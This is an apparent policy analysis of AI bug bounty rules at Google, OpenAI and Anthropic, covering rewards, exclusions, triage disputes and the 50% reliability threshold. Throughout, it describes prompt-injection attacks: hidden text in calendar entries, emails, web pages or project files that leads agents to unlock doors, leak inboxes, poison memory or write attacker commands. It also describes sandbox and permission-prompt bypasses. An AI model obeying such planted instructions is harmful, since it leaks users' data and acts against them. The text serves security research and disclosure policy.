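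Google applies the same multipliers for report quality and novelty that it uses in its general programme. They can raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000 and a $15,000 one to $22,500.

The new top base reward is 50% higher than the Abuse programme's $13,337. Google also pays more than Microsoft for similar attacks. A prompt injection that leaks private data can earn $15,000 from Google and at most $12,000 under Microsoft's current Copilot rules. But the new top base reward is only a fifth of the $101,010 that Google listed in early 2025 for running code on its most sensitive servers, so a hunter who is good at finding both AI flaws and ordinary ones still has reason to prefer the ordinary ones.

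According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a flaw belongs in the AI programme only if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw. If an ordinary programming mistake in the website around a chatbot exposes a database, the report doesn't belong in the AI programme. Hunters must also verify an AI flaw themselves before reporting it and explain the threat in plain language.

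### How Google treats indirect prompt injection

Google's examples of flaws that qualify include two indirect prompt injections. In one, an attacker's text makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes an AI system summarise somebody's email and send the summary to the attacker. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* and Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* both give these examples. However, SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine reported that prompt injections are out of scope, without separating direct from indirect ones.

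The exclusion is for direct prompt injection, in which users type the instructions into their own session. Google treats indirect prompt injection as a method of attack, and the reward depends on what the attack achieves:

- If the hidden text changes the victim's account or data with a clear security impact, the flaw is a rogue action.
- If it sends out private data without the victim's approval, the flaw is sensitive data exfiltration.
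- If it lastingly changes how the AI system behaves for the victim, for example by planting a false instruction in its memory, the flaw is context manipulation.
- If it only changes the wording of one answer, it is probably a content problem and earns nothing.

An attack that makes a recruiter's AI tool follow an instruction hidden in a CV is harder to classify. It was plainly in scope under the 2023 criteria, because the tool's response influences a decision about a person. None of the eight newer categories obviously covers it, since the attack doesn't alter the recruiter's account, leak data or affect more than one job application. Google's list of qualifying flaws isn't exhaustive, so the panel could still pay, but a bug hunter can't count on a reward.

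Four sample reports show how the rules work in practice:

| Report | Classification | Maximum base reward |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar invitation with hidden text makes Gemini unlock the victim's front door | Rogue action | $20,000 |
| A hidden instruction in an email makes Gemini send a summary of the victim's inbox to the attacker | Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 |
| Gemini insults the user | Content problem | None |
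| Gemini gives the user a wrong answer | Content problem | None |

The calendar report closely matches an example in *Google*, an article about the launch on the German technology site heise. In that example, a manipulated calendar entry opens smart shutters and switches lights on or off.

Google's example puts the email report under data theft, though it could arguably count as a rogue action too, since the AI system sends a message from the victim's account. If the same hidden instruction also deleted the victim's messages, the hunter would have a good case for the $20,000 category, because the panel pays the highest reward that fits.

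Google pays nothing for a rude answer, even if the user spent weeks finding a way to provoke it. It normally pays nothing for a wrong answer either, but if an attacker caused the error by planting false information that persisted in someone else's assistant, the flaw could count as context manipulation, worth up to $5,000.

### Should jailbreaks earn a reward?

Google doesn't pay for reports of jailbreaks, direct prompt injections or alignment problems (cases where a model doesn't behave as its developer intended), and asks people to submit them through each product's feedback function. In 2025, Google said a bounty isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because its purpose is to bring in security and abuse reports. Google added that in-product feedback records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that its safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour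 and correct it by training the whole model.

Brown and Jaycox had earlier said that duplicates are hard to recognise, that the effect on other users is limited and that a complete fix is difficult.

Ordinary users come across rude or wrong answers by accident and can report them in seconds, so it matters little if skilled people put less effort into finding them without pay. Thousands of these reports are probably more useful to Google than a few expert ones for correcting a common fault through training.

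Some jailbreaks take weeks to find. If a hunter spends 40 hours on one and values each hour at $50, the search costs $2,000, but reporting the jailbreak through Google's feedback function pays nothing. Anyone who depends on bounties for income would do better to look for a flaw that leaks email.

Some skilled people will still look for jailbreaks without being paid. The hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed valued learning almost as highly as money, and Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that researchers were doing a great deal of work on jailbreaks although Google didn't pay for them. But those researchers may have little reason to tell Google before they tell everyone else. To earn a reward for an ordinary flaw, a hunter must give the company reasonable time to fix it before publishing, but Google offers no reward that would encourage someone who has found a jailbreak to wait.

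Google's argument about technical details isn't conclusive either. It is a good reason to collect reports inside the product, but Google could still pay for them by giving each report a reference number that the hunter uses to claim a reward. The difficulty with duplicates is a stronger argument against paying, because a reference number wouldn't help staff decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.

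Grants avoid some of that difficulty, because Google can pay a researcher for a period of work without deciding who was first. In December 2024, Brown and Jaycox announced plans for grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws. They hoped to learn how to measure the harm from a jailbreak and how to recognise duplicates. Jailbreaks were still out of scope ten months later. Grants could pay for skilled work that the feedback function doesn't attract, but only from people Google already knows to ask.

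Google's policy is sensible for everyday bad answers. It is much less convincing for rare jailbreaks that get a model to give seriously dangerous help, because a few skilled searchers matter more there than many people filing casual reports.

### What Google has paid for AI flaws

Google said in October 2025 that it had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws since 2023. Its figures for particular periods and events show that most of the money went to hunters at invitation-only events:

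| Source of reports | Reports | Paid | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bounty, October 2023 to early 2025 | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | About $370 |
| Live event on language-model products | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| Live AI event in Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |

The first two rows come from Google's review of 2024 and the third from its review of 2025. The averages aren't directly comparable, because the first row includes many reports that led to nothing. If one in six reports in that row was useful, Google paid about $2,200 for each useful report, close to the average at the first event. The much higher average in Tokyo may be due to better hunters, better targets or more generous rewards.

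These amounts add up to about $542,000, more than the $430,000 that Google announced six months after the Tokyo event. The announced total presumably left out some event rewards.

The later figures are also unclear. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid more than $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* appears to treat the same figure as a running total, including $350,000 from the new programme. Adding $350,000 to the three rows above gives $892,000, which fits a running total but may be a coincidence. A heise report on the 2025 payments puts the new programme's share at $390,000.

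Even by the lower figure, the new programme paid at least $350,000 in under three months, or about $120,000 a month, compared with less than $4,000 a month in the first 14 months of AI rewards. Higher rewards and clearer rules may both have helped, but Google also held an event in Mexico City that October, where hunters earned $566,000 for flaws in AI, Android and cloud products. If the new programme's total includes the AI rewards from that event, much of the increase could have come from a few days of work by invited hunters.

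Google's main rule changes in 2026 concerned programmes other than its AI programme. Paganini (2026) reported in May, in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, that the maximum reward for Android had risen to $1.5 million while Chrome rewards had fallen, as AI tools made many flaws easier to find. Google still expected to pay more in total than in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. The Chrome programme has had reward categories for AI features since 2025, so the cuts may have lowered its rewards for some AI flaws. Google doesn't appear to have changed the AI programme's reward table, and its October pause on reports of product flaws applied only to the open-source programme.

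## OpenAI's separate bounty for safety and abuse

Google put security and abuse flaws in its AI products into one reward table, but OpenAI handles them separately. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a second public bounty, the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays up to $7,500 for reports of some harms that aren't security flaws. Much of the program covers agents, which are AI systems that browse the web, send messages or run programs on a user's behalf.

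OpenAI previously refused to pay for almost any problem with a model's behaviour. It still excludes jailbreaks, but now judges many other problems individually, by whether they could cause real harm and have a specific fix. The new bounty seems to have paid out very little so far, with six rewards in total by one count from mid-2026.

### The 2023 position

When OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023, it asked researchers to report model safety issues through a separate form. OpenAI said this was because these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

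A flaw is discrete if staff can tell it apart from other flaws, which they must do to recognise duplicates. It is fixable if a developer can make a change that stops it. A missing access check on an invoice page meets both conditions, but a jailbreak often meets neither, because users can reword it and retraining may not stop every version.

By July 2024, OpenAI had put a warning in capitals above its list of excluded model issues, telling readers to stop and not skim, presumably because many hunters had been reporting those issues anyway. The list included getting a model to write malicious code, make up secrets and pretend to be a computer. OpenAI offered safe harbour for research on these issues but no reward unless the output also had a security effect that staff could verify directly. It might also occasionally reward academic research on model safety.

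This rule could also exclude flaws that had a clear victim and a possible fix. In 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that attackers could plant false information and malicious instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI closed the report and called the flaw a safety issue, not a security concern, according to a passage quoted in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier, 2024). Rehberger then built a demonstration, described by BGR, in which ChatGPT sent a user's conversations to an attacker. OpenAI could stop that by blocking the route by which the data left, without solving model safety in general.

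In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) still excluded jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its policy on CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for security flaws.

### What the new bounty covers

A report to the Safety Bug Bounty must concern the design or implementation of a current OpenAI product. It must describe a problem that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm and that OpenAI can address through a clear set of steps. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI as saying that it wants to reward "bug fixes" and cannot reward "requests for general product improvements". OpenAI therefore still uses the 2023 test, but applies it to each report instead of ruling out the whole subject.

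SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500. To receive it, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and include clear recommendations for fixing it. OpenAI decides the amount at its discretion.

OpenAI listed three areas in its announcement:

| Area | What can earn a reward | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
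| Agents | Third-party text that hijacks a user's agent; an agent performing a disallowed action on OpenAI's website at scale; other harmful actions by an agent | Hijacking must work at least 50% of the time; harm in the last group must be plausible and material |
| Proprietary information | Model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning; flaws that expose other OpenAI secrets | The information must be proprietary |
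| Account and platform integrity | Getting past controls on automated use, manipulating the signals that make an account look trustworthy, evading a ban | Access beyond a user's permissions belongs in the security bounty |

In a typical hijacking report, a user might ask ChatGPT's browser agent to compare hotel prices. One hotel's page contains hidden instructions to open the user's email and paste the latest message into a form. The agent follows them, and the hotel's owner can read the message. To test this, the hunter has to act as both attacker and victim, because OpenAI allows attacks only on test accounts that the hunter owns.

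An agent's behavior can also qualify when no attacker's text is involved. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's examples include agents that exceed their permissions or act when the user doesn't properly understand what they are about to do. The bounty also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to email, file storage and other services. Hunters who test those connections must follow the other company's terms as well as OpenAI's.

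The second area mostly protects OpenAI itself. Its reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and OpenAI doesn't normally show users all of that text, which a competitor could use to train its own model. Hunters have trouble telling whether they have found the real hidden reasoning, because a model can invent a convincing account of it and only OpenAI can check the output against its records.

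Reports in the third area are the most like ordinary bug reports, because staff can reproduce the problem and a developer can fix it. For example, a banned user might be able to return within a minute by changing one setting. Such flaws cause harm indirectly, because banning people who misuse a model achieves little if they can easily come back.

### Is prompt injection fixable?

Prompt injection may not pass OpenAI's own test. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that these attacks on browser agents may never be completely eliminated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Three months later, it began offering rewards for reports of them in a programme meant for bug fixes.

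A company can fix a particular attack without ending the whole class. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attacks to find individual exploits and patch them before criminals use them. OpenAI had also fixed ShadowLeak, an attack in which text in an email could make an OpenAI agent leak the user's data. The researchers who found ShadowLeak told The Record that the same technique could work through Google Drive, Dropbox and other connected services. One change to how the agent sends data out might stop all of these attacks.

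Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune (2025) that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change "the underlying dynamic". He thinks agents need much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow.

OpenAI's December fix included a model trained against the new attacks. A company can also train a model against a newly found jailbreak, with the same risk that a variation will still work. Yet OpenAI pays for reports of the first kind of attack and not for jailbreaks. As at Google and Microsoft, whether the attack has a victim explains this better than fixability alone.

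### Choosing between two programmes

OpenAI's safety and security teams triage reports together and may move a report from one bounty to the other, so a hunter who picks the wrong form shouldn't lose the reward just for that. This matters for the hotel example, which involves both a hijacked agent and a leak of private data.

The choice of programme can still affect the reward. In March 2026, the safety maximum of $7,500 was slightly above the $6,500 OpenAI had listed for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed the safety bounty's rules or rewards since then, and Pogorelec described the November increase as applying to security bounties. If the safety maximum is still $7,500, a critical security flaw in a core product can now earn four times as much. Google's panel pays the highest reward a report qualifies for, but OpenAI didn't promise this when it announced the safety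 bounty.

OpenAI may also pay for problems outside the three areas, case by case, if they have "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps". For example, a shopping agent might ask the user to approve a purchase without mentioning that the charge will repeat every month. A report of this would have a good chance, because the user loses money and OpenAI could require the agent to show repeat charges before asking for approval. A complaint that ChatGPT flatters people in distress could describe a more serious harm, but if the only remedy is to retrain the model to behave better generally, OpenAI could call it a product improvement.

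This clause favours flaws in the software around a model, because an outsider can suggest an extra confirmation step without seeing any code but usually can't say how OpenAI should retrain a model. The reward is also too uncertain for hunters to plan around. If a hunter has a 10% chance of finding a problem and OpenAI accepts one in five such problems, even the maximum reward adds only $150 to average earnings.

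### Why rude answers and searchable facts earn nothing

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. As with Google's similar exclusions, the argument is that a rude answer affects only the user who provoked it, and information that is easy to find adds little to what people could already do.

Hunters could also produce these reports in almost unlimited numbers. If OpenAI paid its $250 minimum for every new way to make ChatGPT swear, a hunter who found four a day would earn $1,000 daily without making users any safer.

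The harder cases are jailbreaks that produce dangerous help a search engine wouldn't easily provide. OpenAI excludes these from the public bounty too. Its explanation, quoted in the Forum essay, is that disallowed content is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", which is essentially the 2023 argument. Private campaigns cover some biological risks, and OpenAI (2026) made one ongoing in July. But someone who gets a model to plan a convincing fraud seems to have no dependable way to be paid, unless OpenAI accepts the report under the case-by-case clause.

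### The 50% rule

OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts staff should make when they check a third-party prompt injection against the 50% rule. The number matters, because a weak attack can do well in a short test and a strong one can do badly. If an attack's true success rate is r and staff try it n times, where n is even, then:

chance of passing = Σ C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k), added up from k = n/2 to k = n

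C(n, k) is the number of ways to get k successes in n attempts. The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others.

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 attempts | Chance of passing with 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% |

In a test of ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 30% still passes about 15% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 60% fails about 17% of the time. Using twenty attempts reduces both errors, but it helps little when the true rate is close to the threshold. At five minutes per attempt, twenty attempts take an hour and 40 minutes.

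Staff also can't rely on a hunter's best results. If an attack works 30% of the time, a hunter who runs five sets of ten attempts has a 56% chance of getting at least one set that passes. Recordings are useful only if the hunter submits every run, including the failures. The success rate may also change before anyone checks the report, since OpenAI updates its models, so a fair rule would use the rate on the day the hunter reported the flaw.

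The main objection to the 50% rule is that a much less reliable attack can do a lot of harm. If 10,000 agents read a web page with a hidden instruction that works one time in ten, about 1,000 users become victims. An attack that works half the time on a page read by 100 agents harms only about 50 users, but it is the only one of the two that meets the threshold. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If seven emails each have an independent 10% chance of hijacking an agent, there is a 52% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice the chance may be lower, because an agent that ignores the first email may ignore the rest for the same reason. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the threshold far too high and recommends lowering it substantially, or even accepting a single case.

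OpenAI's threshold for how often an attack must work is defensible because triage staff need a standard they can check. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once, they need five attempts if it works half the time and 29 if it works one time in ten. At five minutes per attempt, that is 25 minutes compared with nearly two and a half hours, and many reports will turn out to be worthless. Publishing the threshold also lets bug hunters test their own work before they file.

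These are good reasons to have a threshold, but not to set it at 50%. An agent almost never sends a user's inbox to a stranger by chance, so three successes in 30 attempts would be strong evidence that the hidden text caused the leaks. OpenAI could accept a 10% success rate for severe attacks if hunters supplied complete records of their tests, and pay less for less reliable attacks.

OpenAI's detailed rules may already allow something like this. The Forum essay quotes a line saying that OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher can prove that the result wasn't a fluke. This is hard to reconcile with a flat 50% minimum, so a researcher with a severe attack that works 20% of the time has some reason to report it but can't be sure it will qualify.

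### Payments and disputes since launch

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many reports the safety bounty has received, how many it rejected or how often the 50% rule decided the outcome. The available figures come from people who looked at the bounty's page on Bugcrowd:

| | Safety bounty, days after launch | Safety bounty, about April to July 2026 | Security bounty, days after the safety launch |
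|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards since the start | 2 | 6 | 417 |
| Average payment | $500 | $250 over three months | $591 over three months |

The first and last columns come from Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, and the middle one comes from the Forum essay. The essay also gives July 2025 as the start date, so the bounty may have run privately before its public launch. If so, the first two rewards could be older than they look. The average reward in those three months was $250, which is the minimum payment, so every reward must have been $250. That covers five hours of work for a hunter who values an hour at $50, and testing an attack 20 times could take a third of that time.

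The essay's author thinks the most likely reason for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also considers low awareness and a reluctance to pay. Reports that OpenAI moves to the security bounty would presumably count toward that bounty's total, which could also explain the low number. Without the number of submissions, it is impossible to tell whether few people tried the bounty or OpenAI rejected most of the reports it received.

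There seems to be no detailed public account of a dispute over a safety bounty report, but one report outside that program shows how triage can go wrong with a similar flaw. The security company PromptArmor found that an attacker's text could leak data when a developer opened OpenAI's log viewer. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, the report was marked "Not applicable" after four follow-ups. OpenAI hadn't seen the report because Bugcrowd's staff had handled it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published an article.

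The other report shows that triage staff can miss a real problem if they rely on reproducing it. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes ordinary use of ChatGPT that produced what looked like another person's medical information. Triage staff closed the report as not reproducible. OpenAI later reopened it after finding a technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It fixed the problem, gave it the highest severity rating and paid $2,000. Uzonyi believes the information belonged to a real user, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

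Uzonyi recommends that someone with access to OpenAI's internal records check any report of this kind before staff close it. Bugcrowd's staff probably couldn't do this, and OpenAI would have good privacy reasons not to let them. OpenAI's employees could compare the output with stored files and conversations, which might show whether a leak was real even if it never happened again.

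## Anthropic's security rules, clause by clause

Anthropic opened its security bounty to everyone on 7 May 2026, with a reported maximum reward of $10,000, and closed its unpaid disclosure programme the same day. Its published rules run to about 1,300 words. Most of the clauses keep the company from paying twice for one problem or paying for behaviour it intended. Hunters often can't tell from outside whether Anthropic will treat a report as a duplicate or as intended behaviour.

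Anthropic doesn't appear to have changed the rules since, or offered a temporary increase. If it does change them, reports already made stay under the old version. This protects a hunter if Anthropic narrows the scope while a report is awaiting review. But if the clause also covers reward amounts, a hunter who reports the day before an increase gets the old amount. Hunters who expect an increase would then have a reason to delay their reports, which OpenAI's back-payment removed.

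### Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations

Under its security rules, Anthropic pays for flaws in its "infrastructure and code" but not for problems with what its models write, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. People can report these problems to the company by email. A separate bounty for model safety, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, is open to researchers the company has accepted.

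Without the exclusion, Anthropic could have to pay bounties endlessly. In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said it was widely recognised that all deployed models are "jailbreakable to some extent". Other companies mostly exclude the same things. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, hallucinations were in scope in 1 of 7 mentions, and harmful or insecure output was in scope in 10 of 22.

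The useful reports at risk are those about prompt injection, which Anthropic's rules don't mention. If hidden text makes Claude, Anthropic's AI model, send a user's files to a stranger, the attack works through the model's response, but the harm is an ordinary data leak. Triage staff could reasonably classify the report as either a model-response problem or a data leak.

Johann Rehberger, who had earlier reported the flaw in ChatGPT's memory, ran into this problem too. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, on 25 October 2025 he reported a way to steal data through Claude and was told an hour later that the issue was "explicitly out of scope" because it concerned model safety. An hour was probably too short to reproduce the attack and consider its effects, though it was long enough to check the report against a list.

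Anthropic reversed the decision on 30 October, after public discussion, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*. It confirmed that such leaks are in scope and blamed a "process hiccup", as quoted in TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. Yet the rules it published six months later still don't list such leaks as in scope. Anthropic could make this clear with one sentence stating that it pays for prompt injections that leak data or run commands. Google and Microsoft both publish something similar.

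### One payment per cause

Anthropic pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Suppose ten commands in a product rely on one faulty function to check file names. Without this clause, a hunter could collect ten rewards for flaws that a single repair would fix. But the clause also gives a hunter who has found the first flaw no financial reason to look for the other nine, and a developer who doesn't know about them may repair only one command. A small bonus for listing every affected command would help.

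Anthropic also asks for one flaw per report, unless the hunter has to combine several to show the harm. A careful hunter might therefore write ten reports to earn one reward, and staff would have to read all ten.

How much the clause excludes depends on what counts as a cause. All prompt injections share one cause in a broad sense, a model's inability to separate instructions from data, but Anthropic surely doesn't intend to pay only for the first one reported. A better test of whether two attacks share a cause is whether one fix would stop both, but hunters rarely see the fix before they report. The rules also leave open whether a hunter who gets around an incomplete fix has found a new flaw. Some hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed count on being paid again for getting around a fix.

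For ordinary duplicate reports, Anthropic pays only for the first one it receives, provided that staff can fully reproduce the flaw. This condition is sensible because a hasty, unusable report doesn't prevent payment for a complete one that arrives later.

Reports of flaws that Anthropic's staff have already found also count as duplicates. On 3 April 2026, a researcher named Guan reported a flaw in the sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding, according to *Even Claude agrees*. Anthropic had published the repair on 27 March and released it to users on 31 March, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*. This closure is easy to defend because anyone can check when the repair appeared, but a hunter usually has only the company's word that a flaw was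 already known. Four of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees said that being added to the original report reassured them that managers weren't lying.

### Flaws that a redesign will fix

Claude Code can run commands on a developer's computer, and it normally asks for permission first. Anthropic is redesigning how it asks. Anthropic still welcomes reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt, but warns that it will probably close a report as a duplicate if the redesign will fix the bypass.

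This exclusion saves Anthropic from paying for dozens of ways around a mechanism it is about to replace. It is also fairer than Microsoft's similar exclusion, because Anthropic names the flaws and hunters can avoid them.

But under this clause, Anthropic can call a flaw a "duplicate" even if nobody there knows about it, as long as the future design would prevent it. Attackers can use the flaw until that design is in place. If a hunter has a 10% chance of finding such a bypass and thinks there is a 10% chance that Anthropic will pay $5,000 for it, the search is worth only $50 on average, so most professionals will look elsewhere.

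Anthropic gave no date for the redesign, but it is much stricter about flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time before the company publishes such flaws from 90 days to 30 for high and critical ones, and to 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, dates the 30-day limit to 2027 and says the reason is that AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw.

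That reasoning also applies to Claude Code. If several people are likely to find the same bypass, one of them may be an attacker, which makes an open-ended wait for a redesign more dangerous. Anthropic could keep most of the savings by setting a deadline for the redesign and paying for any bypass that still works after that date.

### What the user answers for

In auto-accept mode, Claude Code can change any file in its working folder without asking each time. Other programs may then run those files. For example, a developer's editor might run a build script whenever the script changes. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on rather than a flaw.

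Without the clause, every program that automatically runs a file could lead to another report, and Anthropic can't fix other companies' programs. Anthropic's reasoning is common. Seven of the companies in Piao and colleagues' study excluded AI reports because the model was behaving as expected, and eight because the hunter had shown too little impact.

A user who accepts edits in advance hasn't necessarily agreed to run a stranger's code. Suppose hidden text in a downloaded project makes Claude Code write an attacker's commands into the build script, and the editor runs them. The user may not have realised this could happen. Anthropic could reduce the danger by having Claude Code ask again before it edits files that other programs run automatically, so a report of this problem would be useful. OpenAI's safety bounty might well pay for a similar report. Anthropic's clause covers only the working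 folder, so a report of a trick that changes files elsewhere should still qualify.

Anthropic took a similar position on the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to other services. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that the security company OX Security found that the protocol's design let attackers run code on vulnerable systems and could affect up to 200,000 servers. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the design.

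Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) criticises AI companies for excluding both prompt injection and user error. Real attacks often combine a software flaw with something the user did, so it is unclear who should fix them. The article proposes a written division of responsibility between companies and users, like the one cloud providers adopted. This would help only if users could do their part. A developer can check a build script after a clear warning, but can't be expected to guess which files are dangerous.

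Even the company's view of who is responsible can change during triage. In February 2026, the security company Tenable reported that an attacker could run commands through Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the tool automatically inside a software project. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) gives the timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Tenable reports the flaw |
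| 13 February | HackerOne's bot marks it as a configuration issue, Tenable objects, and Anthropic reopens it with low severity |
| 22 February | Anthropic raises the severity to medium |
| 24 March | Anthropic confirms that it has released a fix |

Tenable knew how to press its case, but a newcomer who received the same first answer might have given up, leaving the flaw unfixed. In the May rules, Anthropic counts GitHub Action flaws as non-core unless they affect a core product, so a similar report might now earn less.

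### The $100 rewards

If a report leads Anthropic only to describe a risk in its documentation, the hunter may get $100. This avoids paying thousands of dollars for a missing warning but still rewards the hunter for pointing out something useful.

The reward depends on how Anthropic responds to a flaw, not on how much harm the flaw could do. If a flaw would earn $5,000 when a developer repairs it, Anthropic can reduce the reward to $100 by documenting the flaw instead, which also saves the cost of the repair. There is no sign that Anthropic does this deliberately, but a hunter who finds a serious flaw in a feature that works as designed has good reason to worry about it. In Rehberger's case, the documentation already advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly, so even the $100 might not have applied.

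Anthropic may also pay $100 when it passes a report to another organisation and that organisation fixes the flaw. This keeps it from paying a full reward for flaws in other organisations' software. A hunter who finds a flaw in a software library that Claude Code uses could earn more by reporting it first to the library's own bounty programme, if it has one. Anthropic might then learn later than it should that its users are exposed.

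### Lower rewards for new products

Anthropic treats products in research preview or beta as non-core for a month after their first release, which means lower rewards. OpenAI, by contrast, plans campaigns with extra money for newly launched features, as Pogorelec reported.

The case for paying less for flaws in new products is that hunters need less encouragement to look for them. Twelve of Akgul and colleagues' 24 interviewees preferred newer programmes, often because they expected more flaws to remain, and the same reasoning applies to new products. If hunters have a 20% chance of finding a flaw in a new product and a 10% chance in an old one, and 60% of those flaws earn a reward, then rewards of $2,500 for the new product and $5,000 for the old one both give average earnings of $300. Anthropic's own staff will also find many of the flaws within weeks, so full rewards would partly pay for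 finding them slightly sooner.

Finding them sooner is exactly what OpenAI is paying for, and the word "beta" doesn't protect anybody's files.

Anthropic's rule also creates a scheduled increase that hunters know about in advance. Suppose a core reward is twice a non-core one, and a hunter has a 5% chance each day of losing a find to someone else. Waiting then earns more on average if the increase is at most 13 days away (0.95^13 = 0.51, so the doubled reward is worth slightly more than reporting at once). Hunters would have a reason to hold back anything they found in the last 13 days of the month, nearly half of the period the rule covers, and users would remain exposed for longer.

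Anthropic's rule treats limited previews and open betas alike. A discount makes sense for a preview that only a few invited customers can use, but OpenAI's approach is better for a beta that is open to everyone.

### Routine exclusions and conflicting clauses

Several other exclusions are ordinary for a web bounty, though each could still lose a useful report:

| Anthropic doesn't pay for | Cost avoided | Useful report it might lose |
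|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Hunters disrupting the service for customers | One cheap request that can crash a server |
| Social engineering, such as phishing | Staff having to deal with fake attacks | A support process that gives strangers access to accounts |
| Missing best practices without a working proof of concept | Lists copied from automated scanners | An early sign of a flaw that is hard to exploit |
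| Dependency hijacking, or taking over outside software that a product relies on | Hunters interfering with other people's software | An abandoned package that an attacker could take over |

Two of Anthropic's clauses about publicly known flaws are hard to reconcile. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes public or comes under attack before a patch exists. Under its main rules, Anthropic decides case by case whether to pay for public zero-days that have had a patch for less than 7 days, but its list of exclusions rules out widely publicised ones that have had a patch for less than 30 days.

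| Age of the patch | Under the main rule | Under the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Case by case | No reward |
| 15 days | Apparently eligible | No reward |
| 40 days | Apparently eligible | Apparently eligible |

Both clauses give Anthropic time to install a patch before it pays for reports that the patch is missing. Perhaps "widely publicised" flaws are a smaller group with a longer limit, but the rules don't define the term. If the 7-day rule is an exception to the exclusion, a hunter might be paid on day 3 but not on day 15, which makes little sense. The most likely explanation is an editing mistake, since the 30-day limit was already in the unpaid disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) closed on 7 May, and the 7-day limit was not.

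The exclusion of "account takeovers" also comes from the old policy. Read literally, it rules out a flaw that lets an attacker into any customer's account, one of the worst flaws a web service can have. Anthropic probably wants to stop hunters from attacking real accounts, which it already forbids elsewhere in the rules. A hunter could demonstrate such a flaw safely with two accounts of their own.

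The rules on publication conflict as well. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to disclose nothing until it confirms in writing that they may, and it sets no deadline for doing so. A researcher whose report is treated as a duplicate of the Claude Code redesign could therefore receive no reward and still lack permission to write about the work.

Anthropic uses the word "discretion" six times in the rules. It keeps the final say on whether a flaw exists, whether an exclusion applies and whether a hunter acted in good faith. Some discretion is useful, since no list can anticipate every flaw and a company needs to be able to correct a mistake like the one in Rehberger's case. But it also means that a hunter who follows every written rule still can't be sure of payment. Discretion is more worrying in the safe harbour clause, where the hunter risks legal action as well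 as unpaid work. Six of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees said they wouldn't consider a programme without safe harbour.

### Do clear rules bring better reports?

*The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) compared the rules of programmes on HackerOne with the number of bugs those programmes had resolved. The rules of the 77 programmes with a detailed history averaged 481 words, and Anthropic's are well over twice as long. Programmes with longer rules generally resolved more bugs.

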